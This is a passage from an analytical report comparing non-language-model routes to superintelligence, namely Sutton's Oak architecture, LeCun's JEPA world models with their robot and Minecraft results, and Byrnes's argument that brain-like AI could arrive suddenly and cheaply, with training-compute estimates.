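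An agent that planned every movement separately could never plan far ahead. Oak is supposed to discover larger units of behaviour for itself. In the abstract of a talk at the NeurIPS conference, *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton describes a cycle of five steps, which a household robot can illustrate:

- *Feature.* The agent constructs a feature, a signal that picks out some aspect of its situation. One feature might be active when the robot is at its charger.
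- *Subproblem.* The agent sets itself the problem of making the feature active, here by getting to the charger.
- *Option.* It learns a solution, which researchers call an option: a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. The robot learns to drive to the charger from anywhere in the house and stop there.
- *Model.* It learns to predict where the option will leave it and how much reward it will collect or lose on the way.
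- *Planning.* It uses these predictions to compare options without trying them. "Go to the charger" can now be a single step in a plan, although it involves thousands of motor commands.

The agent can then build new features from the ones it has, and the cycle starts again with more abstract behaviour. Sutton expects that only computing power will limit how far this can go.

Setting good subproblems is difficult, because an agent could waste its time learning to achieve things that never matter. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that each subproblem should keep the agent's original reward and add a bonus for achieving the feature. The agent then maximises

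rewards on the way + estimated value of the final situation + (*w*⁺ − *w*) × *x*

where *x* is the strength of the feature when the agent stops, *w* is the weight the agent currently gives that feature in estimating value, and *w*⁺ is one of the highest weights it has given it. The bonus lets the agent prepare for times when the feature will matter more. A robot with a full battery has little reason to visit its charger, but by practising the route now it will have the option ready when the battery runs low.

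The researchers tested this idea in a small simulated grid with two rooms and a hallway between them. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the far room and lost 1 for each step in a penalty area on the direct route to the hallway. An option that ignored the original reward took the shortest path, through the penalty area. The option that took the reward into account went around it, and planning with that option was much faster. Planning with the shortest-path option was slower than planning with single moves alone.

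The advantage held in a grid of four rooms where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction, although planning with single moves eventually reached a slightly higher value estimate. These results support one part of Oak's design. But the researchers supplied the features and ran the later steps one after another, whereas an Oak agent would have to find its own features and run every step at the same time.

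### The big world hypothesis

Sutton insists that agents should never stop learning because of a view he shares with his former student Khurram Javed, the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too complex for an agent to do more than approximate it. If so, the best approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing. A robot that moves from an office to a hospital can make better use of its limited memory by learning the hospital's corridors than by keeping a perfect map of the office. It would need to keep learning even if the laws governing the world never changed.

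A larger network doesn't avoid the problem if the agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. Earlier mathematical versions of the hypothesis explicitly limited the agent, for example by capping its memory, but such limits can be somewhat arbitrary. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the agent as a computation running inside its environment, so it remains limited whatever its capacity.

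Sutton and Javed reject synthetic data because it reflects the approximations and omissions of whoever built the simulator or language model that produced it. An agent that trains on a simulated hospital learns the simulator's version of how patients behave. More data from the same simulator won't correct its errors, and may make the agent more confident in them.

This is a good argument against relying on synthetic data alone, but a less convincing one against using any synthetic data. An agent could learn the basics in a simulator and then correct its mistakes in the real world, as pilots do. It could also start by pretraining on human text and correct its mistakes the same way. The hypothesis implies that learning has to continue after release, but not that it has to start from nothing. Sutton's case for starting from nothing depends on a separate claim, that built-in human knowledge eventually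 holds a system back.

### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab in Toronto. Their long-term goal is to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. It would learn from each experience as it happens, without storing or replaying past data. The lab says this approach needs orders of magnitude less computing power and energy than current methods, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*.

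The target is ambitious. By a rough calculation, if the agent used all trillion weights ten times a second, 20 watts would allow two trillionths of a joule for each use of a weight. Reading one byte from the memory in today's AI chips takes roughly ten times as much energy. The agent would therefore have to leave most of its weights idle at any given moment or run on a different kind of hardware.

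The lab's first research post deals with a much smaller problem. After an error, standard training adjusts all the weights that contributed to it, including those attached to inputs that are pure noise. The size of each adjustment depends on a number called the step size, which is usually the same for the whole network. Sutton's older algorithm IDBD gives each weight its own step size, which grows when successive corrections to the weight point in the same direction and shrinks when they cancel out. Weights attached to useful inputs then change quickly, while those attached to noise barely move. Sutton and Javed's NetworkIDBD extends this to multilayer networks. The Next Web reports that in their tests it learned the real pattern where the standard method was overwhelmed by noise.

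The result is relevant to Oak because the design calls for a learned step size for every weight. But it comes from Oak Lab's own tests of a learning rule, and the lab does not appear to have published results from a complete agent.

### A missing algorithm or a missing result

A fair objection is that no agent of this kind has shown broad competence. LLMs write software and prove theorems, while the published tests of Oak's planning cycle used grids of a few rooms. Sutton has worked on reinforcement learning for more than forty years, and researchers described options in 1999, so the lack of a more impressive demonstration is some evidence against the approach.

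Sutton says the missing part is a reliable learning algorithm, not scale. He calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs "fundamentally new ideas", as quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. According to *Rich Sutton’s OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), an account of one of his talks, deep networks still have no reliable method of continual learning, and nobody has a good general way to generate useful new features. Every later step in the cycle depends on these two abilities, so making the system bigger would not help much without them.

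The experiments on plasticity partly support this answer, because standard training failed on easy tasks that the same networks had handled well at first. But the larger networks in the digit experiment declined less, so scale may matter more than Sutton suggests. His answer is hard to test, since a missing algorithm could explain many disappointing results. A better test would be to start an agent with random weights, run the whole cycle in an unfamiliar environment for months, and see whether it learns new tasks faster at the end than at the beginning.

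The discovery of a missing algorithm is harder to forecast than growth in computing power, because there is no trend to extend. Someone could find the algorithm next year or not for decades, and LLM developers could use it too if it worked on their networks. Once it was found, an agent that learns from the real world in real time would still need a year to collect a year's experience. Running many copies would speed this up only if someone could combine what the copies learned. Unless it learned much faster than a person does, an Oak agent might need years to become broadly competent, which would give observers more warning than AlphaZero's nine hours of training did.

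## World models: LeCun's joint embedding architecture

An Oak agent would learn a model of its world as one step in a longer cycle, whereas Yann LeCun makes that model the centre of his proposal. He thinks a machine should learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and then choose its actions by predicting their results. His method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of a scene and leaves out details such as the position of every leaf. Robots using it have picked up unfamiliar objects in laboratories absent from their training data, though they often failed. The method has no comparable results on abstract problems such as planning a business.

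### Why LeCun expects language models to fall short

LeCun told the RAISE conference in July 2026 why he considers LLMs a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). His best-known argument, which he has made in many talks, is that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as there is in all the text used to train a large LLM. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has learned from this data that unsupported objects fall and that a tilted cup spills, which people rarely write down. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what the eye sees is the same from one moment to the next, and because children born blind also grow up to be intelligent.

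He also argues that errors build up, because each token an LLM writes depends on those before it. If every token had an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right only 37% of the time. But the errors aren't independent, and models that reason at length often correct their mistakes. These models now complete tasks that take far more than 1,000 tokens.

Wollowski's 2024 lecture slides, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, list LeCun's further complaints that language models are very limited in planning and in their grasp of how the world works. People also learn from much less experience. *Transformer* contrasts the 50 supervised hours its writer needed for a Florida driving licence with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's driving system has covered. Waymo's system isn't an LLM, however, so poor sample efficiency seems to be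 a weakness of current deep learning in general, which JEPA would also have to overcome.

### Planning by predicting costs

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper, also called "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". The proposed machine has five main parts, with a sixth that adjusts them to the task at hand:

- *Perception* turns images and other inputs into an estimate of the current state of the world.
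- *The world model* predicts the next state from the current one and a proposed action.
- *The cost* is a number that is higher for worse states. Designers fix part of it, much as evolution fixed pain and hunger, and the machine learns the rest by predicting future costs.
- *The actor* proposes sequences of actions and revises them.
- *Memory* keeps past states and their costs, which the machine uses to train the learned part of the cost.

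Planning is then a search for the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ that minimise

*C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*ₜ), where each *s*ₖ = *W*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ)

Here *C* is the cost, *W* is the world model, and *s*₀ is the state estimated by perception. Suppose a robot has to carry a full glass across a room. If the world model predicts that the fast route will cause a spill, at a cost of 8, and that the slow route will lose time, at a cost of 2, the robot takes the slow route without having to spill anything first. Every part of the design is differentiable, according to the summary *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022). This lets the machine calculate how a small change in an action would alter the predicted cost, and improve its plan step by step.

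For long tasks, LeCun wants world models at several levels of detail, for much the same reason that Oak uses options. His usual example is a trip from New York to Paris. The traveller first plans how to reach the airport, then how to find a taxi, and finally how to stand up from her chair.

The paper left most of the engineering open. LeCun compared the paper to an explanation of the principles of rocketry and told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, "I can't give you the details of how we build rockets". Designers could also misspecify the cost, as the researchers did with the reward in the boat race.

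### How JEPA learns to predict

The world model is the hardest part to build, and JEPA is LeCun's method for training it. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied it to video at Meta. Their training works as follows:

1. Take a short video, *y*, and remove some patches to make an incomplete copy, *x*.
2. An encoder, *E*, turns the incomplete copy into a code, a list of numbers for each remaining patch.
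3. A predictor, *P*, receives this code along with markers, Δ, that show where the missing patches were. It predicts the codes of those patches.
4. A second encoder, *Ē*, processes the complete video and supplies the correct codes.
5. Training adjusts *E* and *P* to make the predicted codes closer to the correct ones.

The loss is

*l* = ‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − sg(*Ē*(*y*))‖₁

The bars with a subscript 1 add up the differences between the two codes, ignoring their signs. If the predicted code for a patch is (0.2, 0.7) and the correct one is (0.5, 0.6), the error is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The term sg, short for stop-gradient, prevents training from changing the correct codes directly.

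JEPA's loss does not include pixels, so its encoder can omit details that are unpredictable. If a car passes a tree in a video, a system that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf, although nobody could predict how each one will move. Training encourages JEPA's encoder to omit the leaves from its code, because unpredictable details only add to the error. The encoder can still keep the car's path, which is predictable.

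### Preventing collapse

Because the encoder is free to leave things out, it could leave out everything. If it gave every video the same code, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, but the code would be useless. Researchers call this complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the codes still vary but use only some of the dimensions available, so they hold less information than they could.

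V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by using the stop-gradient and making the weights of *Ē* a slow-moving average of those of *E*. Training then can't quickly make the answers easier, so it has to lower the error by improving the predictions. This works in practice, but an encoder that gave every video the same code would still have a loss of zero. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) call training with such devices brittle and compare designing safeguards to playing Whac-A-Mole.

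Their own remedy specifies how the codes should be spread out. They prove that if nobody knows what tasks the codes will serve, the best distribution is an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. LeJEPA trains on several views of each image, such as different crops. Apart from constant factors, its loss is

*l* = average of ‖*u* − *m*‖² + *λ* × average of ∫ *w*(*t*) |*φ*(*t*) − *e*^(−*t*²/2)|² d*t*

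In the first term, *u* is the code of one view and *m* is the mean code of all views of the same image, so training pulls the views together. The second term, called SIGReg, prevents collapse by comparing the spread of a batch of codes with a perfect bell curve along many random directions. For each direction, *φ* describes the codes' spread, *e*^(−*t*²/2) is the value *φ* would have for the bell curve, and *w* keeps the sum finite. If all codes collapsed to zero, *φ* would equal 1 everywhere, but the target at *t* = 2 is only 0.14, so the penalty would be large. The constant *λ* balances the two terms.

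LeJEPA needs no second encoder, and its core takes about 50 lines of code. Balestriero and LeCun tested it on more than 60 network designs. On ImageNet, a simple classifier trained on the representations from one large, frozen network reached 79% accuracy.

The proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches the ideal distribution. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 codes that had 64 dimensions but used only 48, then adjusted the codes to lower the penalty. Every batch passed SIGReg's test for a Gaussian. When the codes used only 32 dimensions, 90% of batches still passed. Checking more directions didn't help detect the missing dimensions, but using larger batches did. They also found that LeJEPA's accuracy on a smaller version of ImageNet varied by up to 7.7 percentage points with the choice of *λ*, which makes the method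 less robust than its inventors suggested. With a different penalty, Das and Chaudhari matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in less than a quarter of the training. Complete collapse therefore looks manageable, but the best way to keep a code informative is still an open question.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. That is about sixty times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake, so a shortage of visual data is probably not the main reason these systems lag behind children. The team then tested how well V-JEPA 2 could predict what a person in a kitchen video would do one second later. It scored 39.7 on a measure of whether the right action was among its top five guesses, compared with 27.6 for the best earlier system.

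Watching video doesn't teach a system what its own actions will do. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, together with records of the arm's movements. The recordings included failures, and the training used no rewards or task labels. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the encoder's code for the next video frame from the current frame, the arm's position and a proposed movement.

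A person gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The planner rates each plan by the difference between the code it is predicted to lead to and the code of that picture. It samples hundreds of possible movements at random, keeps those with the smallest difference, samples again near them, and repeats. The robot makes the first movement of the best plan, looks at the new scene and plans again.

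The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data, with unfamiliar objects and no further training. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations. Each figure below is an average over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
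| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With so few trials, differences of 10 or 20 points mean little, but most of the gaps are larger. The team also adapted Cosmos, a model that generates video, to control one of the arms. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. At least for these two models, this supports LeCun's view that predicting codes works better for planning than generating pictures.

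People still did much of the difficult work. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system switched between goals on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, both planners looked only one movement ahead. Planning further ahead is difficult because the number of possible plans grows exponentially, and because the model's errors build up as it feeds its predictions back into itself, which is also one of LeCun's criticisms of LLMs.

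### Larger models in 2026

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Meta, does without the intermediate pictures. Its predictors have up to 8 billion parameters, against 300 million for V-JEPA 2-AC, and were trained on 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions from 12 kinds of robot. The largest model controlled a real arm, given only a picture of the final result, and succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. π0.5, a robot model that follows written instructions, scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same tasks. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the two systems had different training and received their goals in different forms, but it does suggest that JEPA has no general lead in robotics.

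RoboJEPA's most useful result for forecasters is a scaling law. The team found that the error in predicted codes followed the curve

error = *e*₀ + *A* × *C*^(*α* − *γ* ln *C*)

where *C* is the computing used in training, *e*₀ is the error that would remain however large *C* became, and *A*, *α* and *γ* are constants fitted to the data. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. Lower error generally meant better planning too, although tasks that needed several steps required training on longer predictions. In simulation, models learned to move an arm at around 10²⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations), but none could push an object to a target below about 10²².

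At least one non-LLM route now has a measured trend, but it is for predicting robot videos and may soon level off. The fitted curve put the largest models close to the minimum error possible with that training method and data. Training on longer predictions lowered the minimum, so it isn't a permanent limit. More computing power alone would probably not be enough to sustain the trend, although RoboJEPA used less than a thousandth of the computing publicly estimated for leading LLMs.

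LeCun's idea of planning at several levels is at an earlier stage. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several JEPA world models, each covering longer stretches of time than the one below. If this approach works on long tasks, a machine could set its own intermediate goals instead of needing people to supply them as pictures, as V-JEPA 2 did.

### Dreamer 4: practice inside a learned world

An agent can also practise inside a world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version needed up to 100 million steps in the real game to find diamonds. Practising without the real environment matters more for robots, which can break things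 while they learn.

Training has three stages. The system first learns to predict video by training on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict when they complete a task. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to practise inside its own predictions. Starting from a moment in the recordings, the agent chooses actions, the world model generates what would follow, and a learned reward scores the result.

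Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long attempts. It made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of attempts. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned only from recordings, used about a hundred times as much data and rarely got further than making sticks. Dreamer 4, like V-JEPA 2, relied partly on human planning, because the researchers divided the job into tasks and gave them to the agent in order.

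A human player could complete 14 of 16 test tasks inside the learned world, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. The new model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so an object may have changed when the player returns to it. The model learned mostly from the video itself. With action records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with records for all of them. If this also holds outside games, a system could learn mainly from ordinary web video, which has no action records.

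Dreamer 4 complicates LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. Like LeCun's architecture, it predicts in a compressed code, but its encoder learns that code by reconstructing the picture. Reconstruction prevents collapse without any special mechanism, since a code that was the same for every picture couldn't reproduce them, but it also forces the code to keep details that may not matter. Dreamer 4 runs in real time on one chip, so models that generate video need not be as slow as Cosmos. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, cites evidence that prediction does more than reconstruction to make a video model's codes useful for action. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches at equal scale on the same long tasks.

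### Generators of explorable worlds

Many products called world models mainly generate scenes. Google's Genie 3 turns a written prompt into a photorealistic place that a user or an AI agent can explore for a few minutes. Users and agents can walk and jump but can't do much else, according to Transformer. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released Atlas in September 2026. It generates up to a minute of video from images, with precise camera control, and reconstructs real places in three dimensions, according to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026).

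Such systems model what a camera would see, which is different from choosing an action. A generated city can look right from above but have no usable streets. World Labs has written that the output of Genie 3 and one of its own earlier models shows "what a viewer would see, not what is". The generators could still matter for superintelligence as simulations for training agents. This would help a company such as Ineffable Intelligence, which needs rich simulations, but only if the generated physics were accurate enough for skills learned in simulation to carry over to the real world.

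All these approaches need far more data than they have. Oliver Cameron, whose start-up Odyssey builds world models, told the publication Transformer that current world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to OpenAI's 2019 language model. First-person video of ordinary tasks is much scarcer than text, so companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

### AMI Labs

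LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and that people shouldn't expect a product in three months or revenue in six. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research result of its own at that point.

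The closest thing to a preview was VL-JEPA, a model of images and language that LeCun and some of AMI's future staff published in December 2025. LeMagIT reports that it matched slightly larger models at understanding images while needing almost three times fewer decoding operations, which is a gain in efficiency rather than a new ability. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and now leads AMI's work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI does not appear to have shown a system that goes beyond the published work from Meta. Its funding is evidence that investors have confidence in LeCun, but it is weak evidence about when his approach might reach general intelligence.

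### Whether text predictors already have world models

LeCun's case would be much weaker if predicting text could itself produce a world model. A 2022 experiment with a network trained on lists of Othello moves suggests that it can. Kenneth Li and colleagues never showed the network the board or told it the rules, but they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that it was using its internal board to make predictions.

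An experiment with New York streets suggested the opposite. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions until almost every turn they produced was valid. But the street map implied by the networks' answers contained impossible roads. When the researchers forced occasional detours, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds for a network trained on the shortest routes, because it often couldn't recover from an unfamiliar turn. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence of an accurate world model.

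The two results are compatible, because what a network learns depends on its training data. Li and colleagues got their clearest results from randomly generated games, which include positions that sensible players avoid. Vafa and colleagues likewise found that random data produced more accurate world models. In a 2025 experiment, Vafa and other researchers trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict forces, it didn't learn Newton's law of gravity.

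All of these were small networks trained on a single subject, so they are weak evidence about today's LLMs. A model that translates a 500,000-line program into another language must have some usable model of what programs do, even if nobody can read it from the weights. LeCun's criticism is more convincing for physical skills. Hafner and colleagues started one Minecraft agent from Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images using far more computing power than was used to train Dreamer 4. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of attempts, compared with 29% for Dreamer 4. Even when both agents learned only by imitation, the one that started from the video-trained world model did better.

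That may not be enough for world models to reach superintelligence first. This report defines superintelligence in terms of intellectual work, so a system could qualify by being far better than people at mathematics, programming and AI research, even if it handled objects clumsily. LeCun needs the stronger claim that abstract reasoning also depends on a kind of world model that text can't provide, and the robot and Minecraft results don't test that claim. LLM developers can also adopt the parts of his approach that work. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to an LLM, and the combined system achieved the best results for its size on several video question-answering tests.

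## Brain-like AI: the argument for a sudden and cheap arrival

Unlike Sutton and LeCun, who want to build the systems they describe, Steven Byrnes hopes that nobody builds the one he expects, at least until researchers know how to make it safe. Byrnes trained as a physicist and studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, a research non-profit. He thinks someone will eventually discover how the human brain learns and turn the method into a program. He expects superintelligence within two years of that program's first impressive result, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups will have enough computing power to train one. How sudden the change would be depends largely on what counts as an impressive result. The computing power needed depends on how much computing the brain does and how much more an early program would use.

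### The argument in six premises

*Foom & Doom 1*, which Byrnes published in June 2025, makes a case with six main premises:

1. *A better algorithm exists.* The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout. It starts with almost no knowledge and can learn vision, language and science.
2. *LLMs lack it.* No amount of scaling, reinforcement learning or scaffolding will give it to them.
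3. *Training will be cheap.* Once someone finds the algorithm, a system can go from random weights to human level on about a thousandth of the computing that trained GPT-4.
4. *Little research will remain.* Between 0 and 30 person-years of work separate the first version that looks relevant to AGI from superintelligence.
5. *It will be quick.* That passage takes between 0 and 2 years.
6. *It will probably start 5 to 25 years after 2025*, so between 2030 and 2050.

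The premises need separate support. The cortex could run a better algorithm that LLMs turn out not to need, and an algorithm could need little compute to run but take decades to perfect. The fourth premise is the most unusual. By Byrnes's account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLM companies automate their own research, puts the same transition at millions of person-years.

### The cortex as an existence proof

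The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Its regions do different jobs, but the job each one does seems to depend a good deal on the signals it receives. In experiments published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed cells that responded to the orientation of lines, much like cells in the visual cortex.

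Byrnes adds that the design must be fairly simple, because it fits in the genome. The genome's three billion base pairs hold less than a gigabyte of information, and only some of that is about the brain. Evolution also had little time to change the design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with essentially the same brain later invented farming, computers and rockets, which evolution could not have prepared them for.

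Nobody knows how the cortex does this. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories about its layers, and the simulations based on them have no practical use. Byrnes takes this as evidence that an important discovery remains to be made. A simple idea can be very hard to find, even when a lot of money is at stake. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in potentially very profitable technologies are rare, but points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize.

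A more serious objection is that the cortex may work much like the networks we already have. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The reader also notes that several alternatives to the transformer match its performance but don't do much better, which suggests that most further gains come from scale. The brain's advantage might then lie in its size, or in the older structures beneath the cortex that supply drives and rewards. In that case, developers could add to an LLM rather than replace it. Byrnes answers that developers already know about the useful mechanisms outside the cortex and use them where they help. His answer is reasonable but relies on his own reading of neuroscience, and the existence of the cortex doesn't show that he is right.

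Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate its neurons and their connections, without needing to understand its algorithm. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simplified simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and a wiring diagram doesn't record how connections change during learning. An emulated adult brain would also start with an adult's knowledge and personality, which Byrnes's system would not have at the start. He doubts that emulation will work before people understand the brain well enough to build brain-like AI directly.

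### What language models are supposed to lack

Byrnes doesn't defend the second premise in detail. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he says he keeps some of his reasons private because, if they are right, publishing them could help someone build the system he fears. Withholding them may be responsible, but it prevents readers from fully assessing a premise on which much of the argument depends.

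In a thought experiment, Byrnes compares LLMs with early humans, who invented science and engineering over thousands of years with nobody to teach them. He doubts that millions of LLMs in a sealed virtual world would do the same, however long they had. An LLM can work out a new idea during a conversation, but it can't build a field on that idea unless the idea gets into its weights. Developers could train the model on its own conclusions, but he expects it to learn its mistakes too and become more confident in them.

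Experiments and proof checkers can catch many mistakes before training makes them permanent, so this argument is more convincing in subjects without reliable checks. Human science also depended on checks from the outside world, which the sealed box might not provide.

In June 2026 Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau". He compared LLMs to the chess program Stockfish, which still gets much stronger every year or two but will never take over the world. LLMs may likewise keep improving at some tasks while remaining bad at others that matter. In the notation used earlier, he still thinks *L* = ∞. This version fits the recent progress of LLMs better, but it is harder to test, because higher scores on tasks that LLMs already do well wouldn't count against it, though an LLM founding and running a billion-dollar company without human help would.

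### The estimate of training costs

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could both run and learn on something like one consumer gaming chip. He compares the training cost with that of GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, would need

2 × 10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

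at full use. Real training runs often achieve less than half of a chip's maximum speed, so two months would be more realistic. A single gaming chip might need three years or more even at full speed. Byrnes thinks one could do it in "many months", which suggests that he expects the total to be even lower.

The estimate rests on his view of what the brain computes, because nobody has an algorithm to measure. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he writes that the brain's calculations need fewer FLOP per second than one good GPU, the type of chip used for AI. A rough check is to ask how fast the brain could be working if 20 years of its activity came to 2 × 10²² FLOP. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so the answer is around 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Other assumptions about the brain give higher totals:

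| Assumption about the brain | FLOP per second | FLOP in 20 years | Time on ten H100s at full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate implied by a thousandth of GPT-4 | 3 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²² | 23 days |
| 150 trillion synapses, one operation each per second | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10²² | 4 months |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 2 years |

The last figure comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. The true figure could be higher still if single neurons perform complicated computations. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed a neural network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Byrnes replies that much of this detail probably does nothing useful. A realistic physical model of a transistor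 has many parameters, but in a computer the transistor only has to switch on and off.

Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. Storing one byte for each synapse in the brain would take 150 terabytes, the memory of almost 1,900 H100s. Byrnes guesses that the brain's information would fit in the memory of a single GPU, and is almost certain that it would fit in the memory of a thousand. For the single-GPU guess to be right, most synapses must hold less than a byte of independent, useful information.

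One comment on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates a human lifetime of brain computation at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. At the same price per FLOP, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000 and a run based on Carlsmith's figure about $400,000. Many small companies could afford either. So training would still be cheap even if Byrnes's estimate of the brain's computing power were off by a fairly large factor, as long as the program uses computing about as efficiently as the brain does, though the first working version might be far less efficient.

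### Why so little research would remain

Byrnes argues that brain-like AI would arrive suddenly because of how it would learn. An LLM can get close to human level quickly by imitation, but a brain-like system would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did. To impress people used to LLMs, it would have to learn language and solve difficult problems for itself. Anything that might stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably have stopped it from getting that far. Most of the work would therefore come before anyone thought the system important.

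He illustrates the difference with deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy and created a new one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. An LLM whose training data contained no language would not start producing it. But ordinary neural networks can do something similar on a small scale. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel (2017) trained agents from scratch to cooperate in a simple simulated world, and the agents invented a basic code with words they could combine.

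Once a program reached human level, its developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, make copies and combine what the copies had learned. They could also look for missing details in about 100,000 papers on the brain, which would be much easier to interpret once someone understood the main principle. Byrnes doesn't see what would slow progress at that stage. He thinks a single training run could take a system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, perhaps within a week.

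The philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of takeoff shows how this differs from other predictions of rapid change:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In scenarios such as *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high, but AI systems do so much research that progress speeds up anyway. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low after the key discovery, so a small human team could make rapid progress before AI contributed much to the research.

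### Greenblatt's case for a slower arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that he expects weaker and more expensive versions to come first. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate big parts of AI research.

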